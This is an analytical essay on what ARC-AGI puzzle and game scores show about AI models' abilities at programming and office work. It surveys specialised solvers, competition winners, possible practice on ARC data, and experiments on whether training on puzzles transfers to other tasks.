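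Four of the models in OpenAI's launch tables have ARC-AGI-3 scores on ARC Prize's list: GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash (35.0%), Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in that order. The rank correlation between their ARC-AGI-3 and DeepSWE scores is 1, although their DeepSWE scores are only 1.4 points apart. The correlation is 0.4 with Terminal-Bench and 0 with FrontierCode. ARC-AGI-2 scores for the same models have correlations of 0.2 with DeepSWE, 0.8 with Terminal-Bench and 0.4 with FrontierCode. The average is 0.47 for both versions. Four models are too few to show that the two versions are equally good predictors, but ARC-AGI-3, the more realistic test, has no visible advantage here.

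Models with very different ARC-AGI-3 scores can also perform about equally well on office work. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%, but Artificial Analysis gave them almost the same rating on GDPval tasks in November. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores may come from different harnesses, but Gemini 4 Argon's results suggest that this would explain perhaps half of the gap.

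According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team points instead to mathematics, arguing that two proofs from the autumn of 2026 required finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring, as ARC-AGI-3 does. One is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an outside force. The other is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Both came after ARC-AGI-3 scores had risen sharply. But GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture when its score was 7.8%, so a model did not need a high score to solve a famous open problem.

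### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

With the games nearly solved, ARC Prize is working on a fourth version, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will address what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas and not only the use of known ones. ARC Prize wrote in September that it was looking into tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

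The organisers think current models can work through an open problem exhaustively once somebody has formalised it. Deciding which problem to pose, or which idea is worth pursuing, is a different skill and a large part of a researcher's job. R&D World describes six-day trials in which AI agents with budgets of $3,000 competently reviewed the literature, ran experiments and wrote papers, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses. Their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from the InnovationEval benchmark.

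A test of invention will be harder to score than the earlier versions. Every grid puzzle has a correct answer and every game has a winning state, so a computer can score them. There may be no correct answer to compare a new idea with, and people may disagree about whether the idea is good, as they often do about the products of paid work.

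## Systems built for the puzzles and models that have practised them

A high ARC-AGI score doesn't imply that a system can do anything other than solve ARC puzzles. GPT-6 Astra and its competitors can also write code and fill in forms, but some systems can only solve the puzzles, and a few of those have matched the scores of commercial models with a tiny fraction of the computing power. General models that have practised on similar puzzles are harder to judge, because their scores reflect an unknown mixture of practice and reasoning.

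### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the Tiny Recursive Model won first place among papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition. The model is a neural network with 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas large language models have many billions.

As *ARC Prize 2025* explains, the network works with the puzzle, its current answer and a kind of scratchpad, all encoded as lists of numbers. It solves a puzzle as follows:

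1. It encodes the puzzle and starts with an initial answer and an initial scratchpad.
2. It reads all three and rewrites the scratchpad. It does this several times without changing the answer.
3. It reads the scratchpad and the current answer, and writes a new answer.
4. It goes back to step 2 with the new answer, for up to 16 rounds.

In the painted-column puzzle, an early round might put the right colours in the wrong cells, and later rounds could move them. The network learns to improve an imperfect answer because training corrects its answers during these rounds as well as at the end. Running the same small network repeatedly lets it carry out a long calculation with few parameters.

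The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4, released a few months earlier, scored 35.7% and 8.6%. The ARC-AGI-1 scores aren't strictly comparable, because the Tiny Recursive Model's comes from public puzzles and Opus 4's from hidden ones. But even if the gap on ARC-AGI-1 disappeared, the two systems would have similar puzzle scores and completely different uses. Opus 4 had a time horizon of 101 minutes on METR's tasks, which the Tiny Recursive Model can't attempt because it takes in and puts out only grids and wasn't trained on language.

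Other researchers have got similar results for even less money. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The training data included the demonstrations from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. The network also learned a separate code for each puzzle, which let it apply different rules to different puzzles.

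CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle with random parameters, learns from that puzzle alone, and looks for the shortest description of the grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

CompressARC might rate well by Chollet's definition of intelligence, since it has no experience beyond the puzzle it is solving. But it is useless for office work, which depends on knowledge. So a test that properly measured intelligence as Chollet defines it would not necessarily predict performance at work any better than current ARC-AGI scores do.

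### Competition winners from 2020 to 2025

A programmer known as Icecuber won the first ARC competition, in 2020, with a set of hand-written grid operations and no neural network. The program tried combinations of operations until some reproduced the demonstrations. This works when the rule is short. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 combinations of two and a million of three, but a trillion of six. Vahdati and colleagues find that rules with more than two or three steps still overwhelm current search methods. Icecuber's program scored 17.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often need several steps.

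Better search has made up some of the difference. Case and Danger built AlexNot, which also has no neural network. It changes programs step by step, using simple pattern detectors to guess which changes to try, and keeps the programs that describe the grids most briefly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle.

The 2024 winners, a team called the ARChitects, used a language model with test-time training. For each new puzzle, their software trains the model a little more on that puzzle's demonstrations. A puzzle has only about three demonstrations, so the software also trains the model on altered copies. In the painted-column puzzle, it could turn every grid by 90 degrees, so that colours fill rows instead of columns, or swap blue for green throughout. The model then answers the test grid with its adjusted parameters.

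Nvidia researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget won the 2025 competition as NVARC. They started from the ARChitects' method, added parts of the Tiny Recursive Model and trained on large numbers of synthetic puzzles. Once a person or a language model has written a program for a puzzle's rule, the program can turn thousands of random input grids into correct output grids. NVARC solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of 20 cents each.

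| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020 winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% | Semi-private |
| The ARChitects (2024 winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% | Semi-private |
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | Public |
| Vakde's network | 44% | 7% | Public |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | Public |
| AlexNot | – | 13.3% | Public |
| NVARC (2025 winner) | – | 24.0% | Private |

The systems in the table differ in almost every technical respect, but their makers all chose the operations, the practice puzzles or the structure of the network to suit grids. The ARChitects did start from a language model that could presumably write a simple email, but their score does not show whether it still could after training on the puzzles.

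### The 2026 competition and its coding agents

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private puzzles. Four teams passed it in the competition's last year. Faisal names the winner as Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model and scored 91.25%. Tufa Labs came second. Entries had twelve hours on four modest graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles, half semi-private and half private, an average of three minutes per puzzle.

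Better general models account for part of the jump from 24%. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes work with Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that anyone can download. When ARC Prize had tested this model without the twelve-hour limit, it solved 42.4% of the semi-private puzzles at a high reasoning setting and 22.8% at a low one. So a team in 2026 could start with a model that already scored higher than the 2025 winner when given enough time.

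*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that solves the puzzles roughly as a programmer would. It runs a 176-billion-parameter open language model inside Codex, the software behind OpenAI's coding agent. Several agents work on each puzzle in separate workspaces, each writing and testing a program that turns input grids into output grids. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and corrects the proposed answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles.

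The agents in Frieder's system do something much closer to software work than anything the Tiny Recursive Model does. They have to state a rule in code, run it, find out why it fails and fix it. A model that is bad at programming would probably do badly in this system, so for systems of this kind a puzzle score should be some evidence of programming skill.

This shouldn't be given too much weight, because the programs are short and each demonstration includes the exact output the program should produce, which customers rarely supply. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* notes that a program can reproduce every demonstration and still get the test wrong, a problem programmers know well from software that passes its tests but breaks in use. In the painted-column puzzle, a program that finds the first coloured cell and fills its column would pass both demonstrations but fail on the test grid,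 which has two coloured cells.

The score also depends on much besides programming. Frieder credits many complementary choices, some of which only let a large model run faster on small hardware. Frieder removed some of the model's sub-networks, called experts, and stored the rest at low precision. If the removed experts mattered for law or medicine but not for grids, the compressed model could keep its puzzle score and get worse in those fields. One entry in each track also used parameters from reinforcement learning.

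Companies have raised the ARC-AGI-2 scores of commercial models by building software around them. Symbolica (2026) let models write and run code and pass parts of a problem to copies of themselves. GPT-5.2 solved 59.8% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by reasoning alone and 70.3% with Symbolica's software. With software from the start-up Poetiq, the same model reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In Symbolica's tests, the weakest model, Claude Opus 4.5, gained the most, rising from 28.2% to 49.6%, while the stronger Opus 4.6 gained only six points.

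Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that repeatedly rewriting candidate programs doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 95%. Customers who buy only the model don't get this software. ARC Prize's official runs of commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 don't allow code, so the link between Frieder's score and programming skill doesn't apply to the scores in a launch announcement.

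Specialised systems also improved. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record for commercial models a year earlier with 37.6%, and it had a time horizon of more than five hours. A 76-million-parameter network is far too small for tasks of that length, whatever its training data.

### Gemini 3 and the colour code

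A buyer can easily tell that the Tiny Recursive Model is a specialist. It is harder to tell how much practice on grids has helped a general model, because companies rarely publish their training data.

ARC Prize found a clue that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons for longer, may have practised on ARC puzzles. The puzzle files store colours as digits from 0 to 9, and ARC Prize's harness sends the model these digits with no mention of colours or ARC. Yet the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both colours match ARC's colour code. A model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get these two right about one time in 90.

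ARC Prize concludes that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data, enough to recognise the format from a table of digits. That is convincing, but it doesn't show that the model had practised on the puzzles. The code appears in papers, blog posts and programs online, and a model could learn it there without solving any puzzles. ARC Prize says it can't tell whether the exposure was accidental or deliberate, or how much it raised the score.

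Deliberate practice would be easy to organise, since a computer can generate the puzzles and mark the answers. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write programs for thousands of rules and use them to generate millions of puzzles.
2. Have a model attempt each puzzle, with plenty of time to reason.
3. Compare its final grid with the correct one and keep the reasoning only if they match exactly.
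4. Train the model on the reasoning that it kept, and start again with harder puzzles.

Outside researchers already do this publicly. SOAR, the runner-up among the 2025 papers, trains a language model on records of its own search for programs. It scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without needing a collection of human solutions.

After enough rounds, few puzzles would be really new to the model. Suppose it has practised on thousands of puzzles in which colours spread along rows, columns or diagonals. It can then recognise the painted-column puzzle as one of this type and only has to work out which variant it is. Someone seeing such a puzzle for the first time has to come up with the idea of spreading colours. Both would draw the same grid and get the same score.

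Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't stop a model from practising for them, because its developer can train it on public puzzles that resemble them. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this a new form of overfitting and asserts that it is happening with both older versions of the test. Vakde says one of the benchmark's attractions is that the public training puzzles contain every concept needed to solve the evaluation puzzles.

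Practice can't fully explain the scores, though, because the hidden puzzles combine rules in new ways. ARC Prize regards it as real progress that reasoning models can handle tasks further from their training data than earlier models could. Training on millions of puzzles may also teach a model something it can use elsewhere, but only training experiments can settle whether it does.

### Right answers from unintended rules

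Another way to find out what a score means is to ask the model to state its rule. Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles meant to be easy for people. The set has 30 puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

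The researchers tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. For each puzzle, a model had to give the output grid and a rule in words that explained it. The models saw the grids either as digits or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code. The researchers compared their answers with grids and written rules from online participants in an earlier study, who had seen the puzzles as images. The table shows how often the grid was correct on one attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

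| | Digits | Digits and Python | Images | Images and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

o3 produced slightly more accurate grids than people did when it received the puzzles as digits, while all three models produced very poor grids when they received images. Judging the rules instead of the grids led to a different conclusion in both cases.

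The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and those that did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row, and a human participant wrote that rule. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them as numbers, and return the second smallest. This fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer on the test, but only by luck, since the digits are arbitrary labels for colours.

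In another puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule correctly. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the digit for their colour, and removed the first two. This method also fitted the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid on the test.

Such rules were common when the models worked from digits. In that format, the models captured the intended idea considerably less often than people did, even when their accuracy was about the same. With images, a substantial share of the models' rules did capture it, but the models couldn't turn the rule into a correct grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, for instance, and o3 improved most when it could analyse the image with Python. So accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with digits and understated it with images.

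An unintended rule can do real damage at work. For example, an assistant might conclude from three sample invoices that the amount due is always the largest number on the page. It would process invoices correctly until one had a long account number. The assistant would get full credit on a test that marks only the final answer, as long as the test invoices looked like the samples.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because people never saw the digits and so couldn't be misled by their order. The researchers also stress that unintended rules are a mismatch with the way people see the puzzles, not errors. A model may not have used the rule it stated, although its grid matched the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked. The models are from 2025. Newer ones score far higher on ARC-AGI, and their rules may have improved as well.

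### What a score is evidence for

If a general language model that has never practised on grids scores 40% on ARC-AGI-2, that is good evidence that it can infer unfamiliar rules, which may well help it with an unfamiliar spreadsheet. The same score from a small network trained only on puzzles is evidence of skill at puzzles. Most commercial models are somewhere in between. The early version of o3, for instance, had trained on three quarters of the public training puzzles. Developers know roughly how much their models have practised, but their customers don't.

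Supporters of the test can fairly answer that nobody claims general ability for the Tiny Recursive Model. People quote ARC-AGI scores for commercial models, which can already read a brief and write code. Supporters argue that the score could still show which of these models reasons best, even if a tiny puzzle solver can also do well on the test.

This answer rebuts the crude objection that puzzle scores mean nothing, but it depends on knowing more than the score, namely that the system is a general model with proven uses. It also doesn't address general models that have practised the puzzles. A company can add the synthetic puzzles that helped NVARC win to a general model's training data, and the model's score would rise whether or not its other abilities improved. If a competitor spent the same money on training data from accountants, its model would score lower on ARC-AGI-2 but might be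 better at accounting.

Some developers of specialised solvers claim wider uses for their methods, though not for the finished solvers. Case and Danger present a version of AlexNot that rediscovers known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse measurements. Imbue says its method applies to a wide range of reasoning and optimisation problems. ARC Prize thinks general-purpose versions of such methods are possible wherever software can check the result. These claims may be right, but the evidence for them has to come from those other problems. AlexNot's score of 13.33% on the puzzles, for example, adds little evidence that it can find equations.

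### What hidden and redesigned tests can fix

Keeping the puzzles hidden prevents a system from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar puzzles, so ARC Prize has also changed the test.

The move to ARC-AGI-2 initially lowered the scores of a specialist system and a general model by about the same amount. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that, as of May 2025, the 2024 winner scored 56.0% on the old version and 2.5% on the new one, while o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% and 3.0%. ARC Prize regards scores below 5% as mostly noise, so these scores couldn't be used to distinguish a puzzle solver from a model that people were using to write software. Vahdati and colleagues found that all seven systems they compared did worse on the new version, with relative losses from 23% to 77%.

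A new test also loses its advantage as developers adapt to it. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and by December 2026 open systems without internet access had solved more than 90% of its private puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 has followed a similar pattern. Its leading competition entry in the first half of 2026 was Tufa Labs' "The Duck", a small open language model that, according to ARC Prize, writes and runs Python as if each game were a coding problem. Tufa Labs later won that track with a score of 72.56%.

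Frieder's entry, which runs a compressed open model on a single graphics processor, scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard. Its agents try a few moves at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so this information isn't lost when the model's working memory fills up. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which offers much less help with memory. The five-point lead is weak evidence that Frieder's model would do better than GPT-6.2 at a customer's work.

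Small changes to existing puzzles could reveal some kinds of practice. If ARC Prize shuffled the digits that stand for colours, a model that relied on the usual digits would probably do worse, while one that had worked out the rule from the shapes would not. But this would not detect practice on recoloured copies of the puzzles, which systems with test-time training commonly use, because models trained that way could handle the shuffled colours.

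## Experiments that train models on puzzles and test them on other work

Only training experiments can show whether practice on ARC-style puzzles makes a model better or worse at programming and office work. Several groups have run such experiments since 2025, using tests that vary in how closely they resemble the puzzles. Near transfer is improvement on other puzzles, and middle transfer is improvement on mathematics or short coding problems. Far transfer would be improvement on whole software repositories or professional tasks. In people, practice on mental exercises produces little far transfer.

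Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Most also start from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba. The base versions have only been pretrained, and the instruct versions have also been trained to follow instructions.

### Other puzzles

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe a library of more than 100 puzzle generators, some in ARC style, each with a program that checks the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from that category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test had 50 problems, so the gain in cognition is about one problem.

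Training on other categories did not help the model solve ARC-style puzzles. It solved 6.5% of them before training, 4.2% after training on algebra and 4.3% after training on games. The cross-category experiments trained models on algebra, algorithms, logic and games but not on the ARC-style puzzles, so they don't show how training on those puzzles would affect performance on other tasks.

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on about 33,000 examples from a collection of 35 kinds of logic task, including ARC-AGI puzzles, sudoku and ciphers. Its score on KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge, rose from 10.9% to 62.2%. However, the instruct version of the same model scored 54.7% without this training, so ordinary instruction training can produce most of the 51-point gain.

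Practice on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't necessarily help with ARC-AGI-2. In *Enigmata*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ARC puzzles, 36 other kinds of puzzle and competition mathematics. It scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, but only 0.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

Training a model on one puzzle can make it worse at another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Logic Puzzle Baron, a set of logic puzzles with a fairly fixed format. They then tested it on Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its Countdown score rose at first but ended at 2.5%, down from 24.4% before training. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had become too dependent on the format of its training puzzles.

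### Mathematics

Training on puzzles often produces large gains in mathematics. The table shows results from experiments that used no ordinary mathematics problems in training. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. In "knights and knaves" puzzles, the solver works out which characters always lie.

| Study | Model | Training | Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
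| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Knights and knaves | MATH500 | 56.4% | 68.4% | +12.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | Knights and knaves | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 20.0% | +10.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, base | 27 kinds of logic task | MATH500 | 64.6% | 71.8% | +7.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 35 kinds of logic task | MATH500 | 68.6% | 82.0% | +13.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, base | 35 kinds of logic task | AIME 2024 | 4.5% | 19.6% | +15.1 |
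| Stojanovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, instruct | Games | Generated algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% | +21.8 |

Some of these gains may have little to do with the puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao et al., 2025) describes earlier experiments in which models improved at reasoning after training with random or knowingly incorrect rewards, or on a single example. These effects were often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to use mathematics they already knew, and training on almost any task with automatically checked answers might have done the same.

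In the games experiment, the model's algebra score nearly doubled, although it barely learned the games and reached only 3.3% on one it had not practised. Because it had little game skill to transfer, it more likely picked up a general habit, such as working step by step or giving its answer in the right form. Stojanovski and colleagues think instead that skill at satisfying constraints carried over from the games.

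Test conditions can also change a score by as much as training does. The two studies that used the base version of Qwen2.5-7B measured its MATH500 score before training at 56.4% and 64.6%. This 8.2-point gap is larger than the 7.2 points the same model gained from logic training in the third row.

Results from Qwen may not apply to other models. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1, which is within the margin of error. Since training on mathematics hardly improved Llama's MATH score, training on puzzles would probably not have improved it more.

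Training directly on a subject also works better than training on puzzles. The 32-billion-parameter model in the table reached 19.6% on AIME after logic training alone. When Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on mathematics and code instead, it reached 34.5%.

Chen and colleagues report that puzzle data also helped a much stronger model, ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters. Adding their puzzles to its training raised its scores on AIME, on a harder mathematics test called BeyondAIME and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. This result is more relevant to commercial models than a gain in a small base model, because Seed1.5-Thinking already had extensive training in reasoning. But the model had little room to improve on the older AIME problems. According to *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the published model scored 86.7% on AIME 2024, about 26 of the 30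 problems, and 77.3% on GPQA Diamond.

### Short programs

Cheng and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer to programming. They collected 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do) and reading tables. For each domain, they trained separate copies of Qwen2.5's 7- and 32-billion-parameter base models on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six domains.

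Before filtering, about 30% of the logic problems came from ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, and BARC, a collection of computer-generated puzzles in the same style. The rest involved ordering objects, following paths through a graph, or working out who owns what.

Transfer was weaker on harder tests. Training on other domains readily improved scores on HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short Python functions. It helped much less on LiveCodeBench, which uses harder problems from programming competitions. Likewise, training on domains other than mathematics raised scores on MATH500 more easily than on the harder AIME. Cheng and colleagues think pretraining had given the models much mathematical and programming knowledge, which training in any domain could bring out. Harder problems required training on similar problems.

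Training models on other domains barely improved their ARC-AGI scores. A developer who wants a high score therefore probably has to train on similar puzzles, at least with models like these.

The study provides limited evidence about the value of ARC practice. Even after training on all six domains, the 32-billion-parameter model solved only 7.6% of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, and the smaller model solved 3.3%. These scores are too low to show how being good at the puzzles would affect programming. The logic training also mixed ARC puzzles with others, which could have caused any effect on code.

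*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) used data that resembles ARC in a different way. A cellular automaton is a grid in which every cell changes at each step depending on its neighbours. In a *neural* cellular automaton, a small neural network determines those changes. The researchers trained models on such grids before the models saw any text, then gave them ordinary pretraining and compared them with models that had started on text.

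The models trained on grids were better at predicting the text of computer programs (p = 0.013) and at solving the school mathematics problems in GSM8K (p = 0.011). Here p is the probability of a gain at least that large if the grids had no effect. The gain was not significant on HumanEval, which requires models to write working code (p = 0.054 with one attempt per problem and 0.35 with eight). Each comparison had only four training runs per group, and the researchers tested only for improvement, which halves the p-values compared with testing for a change in either direction. These results make it plausible that training on abstract grids has some benefit, but they are weak evidence that it helps models write working code.

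### Adding puzzles to a mixture of mathematics and code

Developers are unlikely to train commercial models on puzzles alone. They would add puzzles to a mixture of other tasks, so the relevant comparison is between that mixture with puzzles and without them.

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the base version of Qwen2.5-32B for the same number of steps. They trained one on 35,000 mathematics problems and 9,000 coding problems, and the other on the same collection plus 17,000 logic tasks.

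| Test | Mathematics and code | With logic tasks added | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (very hard reasoning tasks) | 18.5% | 28.6% | +10.1 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning from given rules) | 58.6% | 65.0% | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2% | 57.5% | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 34.5% | 35.8% | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5% | 40.7% | +1.2 |

This is the closest published experiment to the one needed for ARC-AGI, and it has a proper control because the other copy also had reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The gain was 10 points on a test of similar reasoning, but only about one point on mathematics and programming. Logic tasks made up 28% of the second collection. If the training drew on that collection evenly, the copy was trained on considerably less mathematics and code than the other, yet scored at least as well on both.

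The small gains could easily be due to chance. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, 2.3 points is about five questions. On the 279-problem version of LiveCodeBench that Cheng and colleagues used, 1.2 points would be about three problems. Liu and colleagues report one run of each mixture, and a second run with different random choices might reverse such differences. ARC-AGI was only one of the 35 kinds of task.

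In smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues compared training on an equal mix of logic and mathematics with training on mathematics alone. After the same number of steps, the two versions of the model did about equally well on mathematics, although the one trained on the mix had seen fewer mathematics problems. They also found that a version trained on logic and code beat one trained on code alone when both had used the same amount of coding data. That comparison favours the mixed version, because it had also trained on a similar number of logic tasks and so had received about twice as much training in total.

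### Repositories and professional work

No published study appears to have trained a model on ARC puzzles or games and then tested it on SWE-bench, GDPval, the Remote Labor Index or a similar benchmark. The closest evidence comes from programming competition problems, such as those in LiveCodeBench. These problems come with complete instructions and automatic tests, and a solution is usually one short program. A programmer at work has to find the relevant files among thousands and change them without breaking anything else.

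Training on puzzles helped less on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, so it is unlikely to help much with work on whole repositories. Training on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games, which are closer to a coding agent's work, might help more than training on grid puzzles, but nobody seems to have tested this either.

Training on realistic coding tasks, by contrast, clearly improves performance on other realistic coding tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks.

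| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | +4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | +12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | +14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | +10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | +7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | +20.0 |

The improvement across these tests was highly significant and remained so on the tests that came out after Mehta and colleagues had collected their training data. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Still, the experiment shows that 1,700 well-chosen tasks can change scores enough to matter to a customer. Most of the model's failed DeepSWE attempts before training were near misses, and grid puzzles give a model no practice in finishing a nearly correct change to a large program.

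### Whether puzzle training overwrites other skills

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that could show whether ARC training lowers a model's performance at software engineering or professional work, so the lack of evidence of harm is only weak reassurance. Such harm could happen in three ways, and each has some indirect evidence.

Training that improves a model's performance on puzzles can damage its other skills, an effect called forgetting. Li and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, and its average score on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. They classify Countdown as mathematics, but Enigmata includes it among its puzzles.

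The result is much less alarming for commercial models. When Li and colleagues gave the instruct version the same training, its programming average fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%. When they trained the base model on a mixture of Countdown and ordinary mathematics problems, its average fell about three points, to 64.2%. A model with thorough earlier training and varied practice seems to lose far less.

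Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how the model presents its answers. After training on ordinary mathematics alone, the base model's HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests consist of short Python problems, so a real loss of programming skill should have lowered both scores. Li and colleagues gave the model three worked examples on MBPP and none on HumanEval, and they warn that a mismatch between training and test prompts can severely lower scores. Code in an unusable form would still be a problem for customers, but a developer could correct that more easily than lost knowledge.

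The training method also affects how well a model keeps its earlier skills. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy solutions that someone else has written. In reinforcement learning, it learns from its own successful attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two in language models and in models that control robots. When both methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills significantly better.

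Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from those it gave before. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. In an invented example, suppose a model solves the painted-column puzzle by describing the rule in words in 30% of its attempts. In 1% it solves the puzzle with an unusual notation, and in the rest it fails. After training, one copy always uses words and another always uses the notation. Both now have perfect scores, but their divergences from the original model, averaged over the new model's answers, are

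words: ln(1 ÷ 0.30) = 1.2

notation: ln(1 ÷ 0.01) = 4.6

Reinforcement learning will probably produce the first copy, because 30 of every 31 successful attempts use words. Supervised fine-tuning will produce the second if its training solutions use the notation. If Shenfeld and colleagues are right, the second copy should forget more.

Reinforcement learning can still do damage, as it did in Li and colleagues' Countdown experiment. Cheng and colleagues also saw programming and table-reading scores collapse partway through reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. Even so, the finding suggests that, for puzzles, letting a model learn from its own correct grids is less risky than making it copy solutions by another model or a search program.

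### What the puzzles displace

Puzzle training could also use up computing power and staff time that would have made the model better at something else. The model would keep its existing skills and still improve at work, but less than it could have.

Mehta and colleagues raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score by 4.7 points by training it on 1,700 coding tasks. If gains were proportional to the number of tasks, replacing a fifth of them with puzzles that did nothing for programming would reduce that gain by about 0.9 points. The loss could be smaller, because the last tasks in a training set usually add less than the first, and the puzzles might help a little.

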